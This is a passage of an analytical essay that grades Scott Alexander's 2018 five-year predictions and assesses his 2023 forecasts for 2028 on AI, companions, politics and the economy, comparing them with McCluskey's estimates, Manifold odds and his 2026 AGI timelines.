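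Two failed predictions at 50% count little against Alexander, and they cannot show that he was miscalibrated. His relative odds are more revealing, because he thought a private company was more likely to fly a person around the Moon than NASA was to fly an empty capsule there, even though NASA's rocket was much further along in development. SpaceX's first Falcon Heavy launch, nine days before he published, may have influenced him.

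Alexander did well on Bitcoin's price. His three probabilities imply a 20% chance of a price below $1,000, 30% for $1,000 to $10,000, 45% for $10,000 to $100,000 and 5% for anything higher. On the grading date a bitcoin cost between $22,000 and $25,000, within the range he thought most likely. McCluskey's 80% range, $500 to $50,000, also held. Both ranges were so wide that a reader could learn little from them except that the price was very uncertain. Alexander gave Bitcoin only a 40% chance of remaining the most valuable cryptocurrency, which is equivalent to a 60% chance that it wouldn't. It remained the most valuable, and this was his only miss at the 60% level.

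### COVID-19 and the most important trend

Alexander gave a 20% chance that a bioengineering project would kill at least five people and a 5% chance that one would kill at least five thousand. If scientists engineered the virus that causes COVID-19, both happened, and the 5% forecast was a worse miss than any other on the list except *Roe*. One reader who thought a laboratory origin likely suggested that this was the "horrendously wrong" prediction Alexander had been 95% confident the list would contain.

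Even if the virus leaked from a laboratory, it could have been a natural virus that researchers had collected, and deaths from it would hardly count as deaths by bioengineering. In 2021 most US intelligence agencies judged, with low confidence, that the virus was probably not engineered. "No" is therefore the better guess for both items. That would bring the 80% row to 10 of 13 correct and the 95% row to 9 of 9, compared with 9 of 13 and 8 of 9 if the answer were "yes".

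The same reader who had found Alexander too optimistic about self-driving cars defended him on the largest event of the period. Alexander had given an 80% chance that he would completely miss the most important trend, but his section on global risks said that any catastrophe before 2023 would come from somebody doing "something incredibly stupid or awful with infectious diseases". He wrote that even a small scare would bring a massive, panicked response with the finesse of airport security after 9/11, and he expected arguments about what the media should be allowed to discuss.

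This describes 2020 strikingly well, but it is weaker as a forecast, because Alexander hoped such risks would "not be a big part" of the five years and put no probability on a natural pandemic. COVID-19 was also more an event than a trend. If the most important trend was the rise of language models, a grader has to decide whether his conditional sentence about stories and images counts as noticing it. It is hard to say he totally missed either, so his 80% forecast that he would totally miss the most important trend looks wrong, but a grader who chose inflation or war in Europe could mark it right.

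### Shorter and longer horizons

Alexander's 2020 results suggest that he was no better calibrated over one year than over five. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was right on 8 of 16 forecasts at 60% and 16 of 19 at 90%, and for the first time he was overconfident at every level except 70%. Leaving out the 50% forecasts, he got 53 of 78 right when his probabilities implied 59. This shortfall of about one and a half standard deviations is too small to rule out chance, even before allowing for overlap between questions. The yearly lists also include questions about his own life, such as how often he would do push-ups. He made his 2021 forecasts in April, so their horizon was even shorter. Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2021 Predictions* (2022) shows that he began by giving 80% to Joe Biden having an approval rating above 50% and 80% to Andrew Yang becoming mayor of New York, and both forecasts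 failed.

The pandemic explains part of the difference. It disrupted plans and events throughout 2020, while much of the five-year list covered slow changes or the state of things in early 2023, when the disruption had largely passed. Surprises are more likely over a longer period, but their effects also have more time to fade before the predictions are graded.

AI researchers did reasonably well over a similar period. Levermore scored the 2016 expert survey on 32 narrow milestones. He calculated how likely the median respondent had thought each was to be reached by early 2023, and the resulting Brier score was 0.21. Moving all the predicted dates later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and moving them earlier by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29, so the experts showed no obvious bias towards optimism or pessimism. Their longer forecasts were less coherent,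 since the median respondent expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but expected the full automation of all jobs to take 122 years.

Research on forecasting in general is less encouraging. In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's early studies of expert judgement declined towards chance about five years out. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence about forecasts at least ten years ahead and found little useful evidence. Most old forecasts were too vague to grade or had no probabilities, and it was hard to know how difficult the questions had been.

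*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and colleagues, 2023) scored judgements from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster over time on borders. How far ahead people can forecast therefore seems to depend heavily on the subject. Alexander's list loosely fits that pattern. He was right about church attendance, gay marriage and secession, which change slowly or rarely, and did much worse on legislation and rockets.

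## The 2023 forecasts for 2028 and where they stand

When Alexander graded his 2018 predictions in February 2023, he added new forecasts with a deadline of February 2028. McCluskey responded within days, as he had in 2018, quoting eighteen of the new forecasts on Bayesian Investor alongside his own estimates. Sixteen of the eighteen concern AI, compared with seven of the seventy in 2018, and none concerns self-driving cars. With fourteen months left, at least two have come true by any reasonable reading, and three more probably have come true or will.

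Alexander also turned ten of the forecasts into questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The last column gives the odds there in June 2026.

| Forecast | Alexander | McCluskey | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI visibly moves a big economic indicator | 15% | 12% or 20% | 42% |
| Big tech clearly ahead of AI-only companies | 25% | 20% | 27% |
| Gary Marcus still finds three absurd failures | 30% | 25% | 40% |
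| AI plays any computer game, with unlimited practice | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| The same without practice | 10% | 30% | 43% |
| Useful AI with a scratchpad or stable memory | 50% | none | none |
| Short cartoon to order | 40% | 75% | none |
| Film to order, equal to a big-budget one | 2% | 6% | 32% |
| Publishable philosophy paper | 65% | 70% | none |
| Poetry Alexander can't tell from his favourite poets' | 70% | 80% | 50% |
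| AI-designed drugs raise new drug applications | 20% | 15% | none |
| Something as exciting elsewhere in science | 30% | 30% | none |
| 350,000 Americans with an AI therapist or coach | 5% | 6% | 92% |
| 350,000 Americans with an AI romantic companion | 33% | 40% | 87% |
| AI at least as big a political issue as abortion | 40% | 80% | 92% |

The last row combines two outcomes because the Manifold question combines them. Alexander gave a 20% chance that AI would be the bigger issue and a 20% chance of a tie, while McCluskey gave 55% and 25%. On big tech, Alexander gave a 50% chance that the two kinds of company would be about level and a 25% chance that big tech would still be clearly behind.

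In one of the other two AI forecasts, Alexander gave a 70% chance that made-to-order pornographic deepfakes would be technically possible and a 30% chance that ordinary people could get them. In the other, he gave a 25% chance that people worried about offensive chatbots would treat people worried about AI causing extinction as clear allies, a 35% chance that they would treat them as clear enemies, and a 40% chance that "it's complicated". Outside AI, he gave a 5% chance of an artificial biological catastrophe worse than COVID and an 80% chance of a ceasefire in Ukraine.

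McCluskey expected more from AI than Alexander did on most items, and the gap on computer games is larger than it looks in the table. He gave 40% and 45% chances that the two games questions would be too hard to resolve. If they can be resolved, his forecasts work out to about 58% with practice and 55% without, compared with Alexander's 25% and 10%.

By June 2026, Manifold's traders also gave much higher probabilities than Alexander had on seven of the ten questions. On the big tech question, the odds had hardly moved, and on the poetry and Marcus questions, traders expected less of AI than he had. The comparison is rough because Alexander reworded several forecasts when he turned them into markets.

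### More criteria and the limits of scaling

In 2018 Alexander predicted only that AI would beat a top human player at StarCraft, but his 2023 forecast about games is much more careful. An off-the-shelf AI must reach the level of a mediocre human at a randomly chosen game after playing any number of games against itself. Programmers may spend a few days connecting it to the game but may not redesign it. In the harder version, the AI must initially play about as well as a first-time human player and improve at a similar rate, or up to ten times slower. He again set no limit on how fast the AI can act during a game, an omission that had caused much of the argument about AlphaStar.

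He also used finer probabilities, such as 33% and 65%, where the 2018 list had mostly used multiples of ten. But many of the forecasts still depend on his judgement. Only he can say whether he can tell a machine's verse from Byron's, Pope's or Tennyson's. The philosophy paper need not appear in a journal "if everyone agrees" that it is good enough, but that condition is hard to meet because philosophers seldom all agree about a paper.

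Part of his caution in 2023 came from doubts about scaling, which means improving models by training them on more data with more computing power. In the grading post, he wrote that GPT-4 would in theory run into fundamental limits, for example by using all the text ever written as efficiently as possible. He had heard of easy ways around this and thought they would probably work. He also saw money as a constraint. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million, which a company like Apple, with $20 billion a year for research, could easily exceed. But two more tenfold increases would bring the cost to $10 billion, which he called bet-the-company money even for large firms. He still expected scaling to bring gains, perhaps with "hiccups".

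Companies found a way around the shortage of text by training models, from 2024, to reason at length about problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's o1, released that September, worked through a problem in writing before answering, which is enough to count the scratchpad forecast as already met. Memory is less settled, but either one was sufficient. McCluskey had declined to give a number because he found Alexander's requirement that the product fulfil "the promise of that model" too vague.

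### Films, science and easy questions

The cartoon forecast has also already come true. Alexander asked only for a short clip that "kind of resembles what you want", and several video generators now produce one from a written prompt, so McCluskey's 75% was clearly the better forecast.

An AI-made film equal to a big-budget one remains unlikely by the deadline. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* describes an attempt from July 2026, in which a YouTube hobbyist had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 coordinate eleven other models to adapt William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*. Fable's first storyboard ran to 49 minutes, though its instructions were to make a feature film. The best video generator made clips of no more than twelve seconds. Only 13% of the footage was good enough to keep, and one viewer noticed that characters admiring a waterfall were looking away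 from it. At the best generator's price, all the footage would have cost about $5,100.

The hobbyist called the result a failure but expected all these problems to be fixed by the end of 2027. Even that would leave little time to get from a film that makes sense to one that matches a studio's. Alexander's 2% may still have been too low. His Manifold question, *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full*, is a slightly easier test because the film need only be "more or less comparable" to a big-budget one and public access isn't required. Traders gave that a 26% chance in April 2026 and 32% in June.

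Alexander's forecast of something in science as exciting as a surge of AI-designed drugs is on course, at least if he counts mathematics. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a summer 2026 issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, describes the newest models as "shooting past the best humans at much of math and coding". The film-maker treats disproving the Jacobian conjecture, a long-open problem in algebra, as something a language model has already done. The surge of drugs itself looks unlikely if it means applications for approval, because clinical trials usually take years and few drugs designed since 2023 could finish them by early 2028. McCluskey gave a 30% chance that AI would notably raise the number of applications for any reason. He thought AI was more likely to make dealing with the regulator easier than to design great drugs.

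The Marcus forecast cannot be decided as worded. It requires three fairly normal situations in which, more than half the time, the most advanced language models make ridiculous errors that a human teenager would not make. In Manifold's *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to*, Alexander lets somebody else play Marcus's part and rules out bizarre, hacking-like tricks. A trader there cites Marcus's claim that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs. The shortest solution has 255 moves, so a failure may reflect the length of the task more than a lack of understanding. A better candidate is in *Links For October 2025* (2025), where Alexander notes that chatbots asked for a one-word answer often agree that mammoths were still alive "in December".

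Marcus might find examples more easily in pictures and video, since the film-maker found that current models are still weak at vision and timing. But Alexander's phrase "language AIs" may restrict him to text.

### Companions and therapists

Alexander's threshold of 350,000 people is about one American in a thousand. For the forecast about romantic companions, he counts only people who talk to the AI at least weekly. He will accept a company's figures or his own impression that the phenomenon is big enough as evidence.

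In May 2026, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* surveyed Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, a group it put at 27% of adult internet users. About 9% of them had used it for romantic chat in the previous six months, or about six million of the roughly 250 million adults online. The forecast would come true if only one in seventeen of those six million talked weekly to an AI they think of as a partner. The survey doesn't show how many do, and some may have tried it once as a joke.

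Results from other surveys vary widely, mainly because the questions differ. Psychiatric Times (2026) cites a Brigham Young University study in which 31% of young men and 23% of women reported having talked with an AI romantic partner. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots* reports a survey of 2,000 adults under 40 in which only 1% said they already had an AI companion. That share of Americans the same age would be about a million people, but in the survey it was only about twenty respondents. A user count from a company could settle the matter, but the figure from the companion app Replika in The Washington Times (2025) is only the share of paying users who call the relationship romantic, which is 60%. The forecast is on course and has probably been met already.

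The word "advertised" makes the therapist forecast undecidable. The forecast requires 350,000 Americans to talk at least monthly to an AI advertised as a therapist or coach. McCluskey correctly expected millions to use AI in that way, but he saw almost no chance that companies would advertise a therapist. Half of the people in Elon University's survey said they talk through personal problems or feelings with AI, which would be over thirty million Americans. Most of them use general chatbots, with ChatGPT far ahead at 83%. The title of Alexander's market omits "advertised" and refers only to "an AI therapist or coach", which probably explains much of the jump from 5% to 92%.

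### AI and abortion

Alexander has already conceded one forecast, in which he gave a 20% chance to AI overtaking abortion as an issue. In *Links For December 2025* (2025), he linked to polling from the Democratic analyst David Shor and wrote that, if taken seriously, it showed AI was already a bigger issue than abortion, climate change or the environment. He added, "I fail my 2023 prediction".

He conceded too early, because the question is about 2028 and even then one miss at 20% would prove little. If AI comes out ahead, his logarithmic penalty will be 1.61, compared with 0.60 for McCluskey.

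Traders also disputed the evidence. In Manifold's *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue*, one argued that people may pick AI from a list because it sounds important, but hardly anyone would name it unprompted. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* quotes the similar view that American voters widely dislike AI but few treat it as a priority. A third of voters put the economy first, and even immigration is the top issue for only 7%.

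Alexander's market uses a broader standard that combines talk in elections, money for interest groups and each issue's share of the political conversation. A trader on Manifold guessed that abortion had attracted between $250 million and $500 million in the 2024 elections, and expected spending on AI to reach about $200 million in 2026 and pass abortion by 2028. Abortion still has more single-issue voters. By these criteria, AI is on course to be "at least as big" an issue as abortion, but it is less clear that it will be bigger, an outcome to which Alexander gave a 20% chance.

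### The economy and the technology companies

The economic forecast cannot be settled as worded, because Alexander did not say whether spending on AI counts as a direct effect of AI. Building data centres adds to GDP even if the models inside them never make anyone more productive. McCluskey ran into a related difficulty and so gave two probabilities, 12% on a strict reading and 20% if interest-rate futures count as an indicator and a rise in them probably reflects AI. The market requires most economists to attribute a visible break in the trend directly to AI, and traders still put the probability of that at 42%.

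Alexander's forecast comparing big tech with AI-only companies is ambiguous because he listed DeepMind as AI-only. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 and merged it with its other main AI group two months after he wrote. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely for the best language model, while Google's video generator led a public ranking in July. Alexander gave a 50% chance that the two kinds of company would be "about level". That fits the 2026 evidence fairly well, but the grade depends on whether DeepMind counts as big tech or AI-only.

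### How Alexander forecasts AI now

In June 2026 Alexander collected his current views in *My AI Opinions*, partly because somebody had misinterpreted them. He now gives probabilities for advanced AI arriving by several dates instead of one deadline, though most of his forecasts about safety and politics are still single probabilities. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He considers 2031 the most likely single year, which is earlier than his median because his forecast has a long tail of later dates.

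His main argument is that AI already has the raw intelligence but gets confused, makes things up and loses track of its situation. The research group METR reports that the length of task AI can complete has been growing exponentially, and he expects it to pass human level near the early end of his range. A month later, the hobbyist film-maker pointed out that models had saturated METR's test, which makes it a poor guide to whether the trend is continuing. Human-level AI could arrive sooner if AI speeds up its own development, which Alexander calls one of the biggest blank spots in his model. It could take longer if memory proves a serious obstacle, or if computing power runs short around 2028, which is a new version of his 2023 worry about scaling.

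He forecasts what AI will be able to do separately from how much it will be used. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. He also gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work within three years of AGI's arrival, and a 50% chance within ten. If the AGI and three-year estimates are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. Someone who hears only the AGI forecast could easily expect much faster change than he does.

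Alexander also denies having changed his mind since *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress that he helped to write. At the time, he put the chance of progress that fast at only about 20%. He mostly defers to the group behind the scenario, and prefers the later dates of its member Eli Lifland to those of Daniel Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project has also revised both men's forecasts. In one quarterly update, it moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

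Some of the 2026 numbers will be much harder to grade than anything on the 2028 list. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity, and says the chance would be 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encouraged. Nobody can check the second figure, because it applies to a world that doesn't exist. He also admits that he may stick to 20% for AI catastrophe overall partly because it sounds neither too high nor too low, and that he rounds because people get angry at figures like 18%.

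*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, disputes Alexander's expectation that AI will soon forecast far better than the best humans, while granting that he hedged it. The newsletter's writer had earlier compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues, and found the markets only slightly more accurate. The writer argues that answering most questions is like forecasting next month's weather, because even a very intelligent forecaster soon reaches the limit of what anyone can know.

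The writer also thinks Alexander concedes too much to people who regard AI as a "normal technology" and believe humans are already near the ceiling in most fields. Even if they are right about forecasting, little follows about AI in other fields, just as nobody would judge a machine's intelligence by how it does at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck.

The first argument is convincing for sports, where the favourite often wins only 60% of the time and forecasters can't do much better than give those odds. It is weaker for questions like those on the 2028 list. Alexander and McCluskey had much the same public information in February 2023, but one gave a 20% chance that AI would become a bigger political issue than abortion and the other gave 55%. When forecasts differ that much, a better forecaster could still do considerably better.
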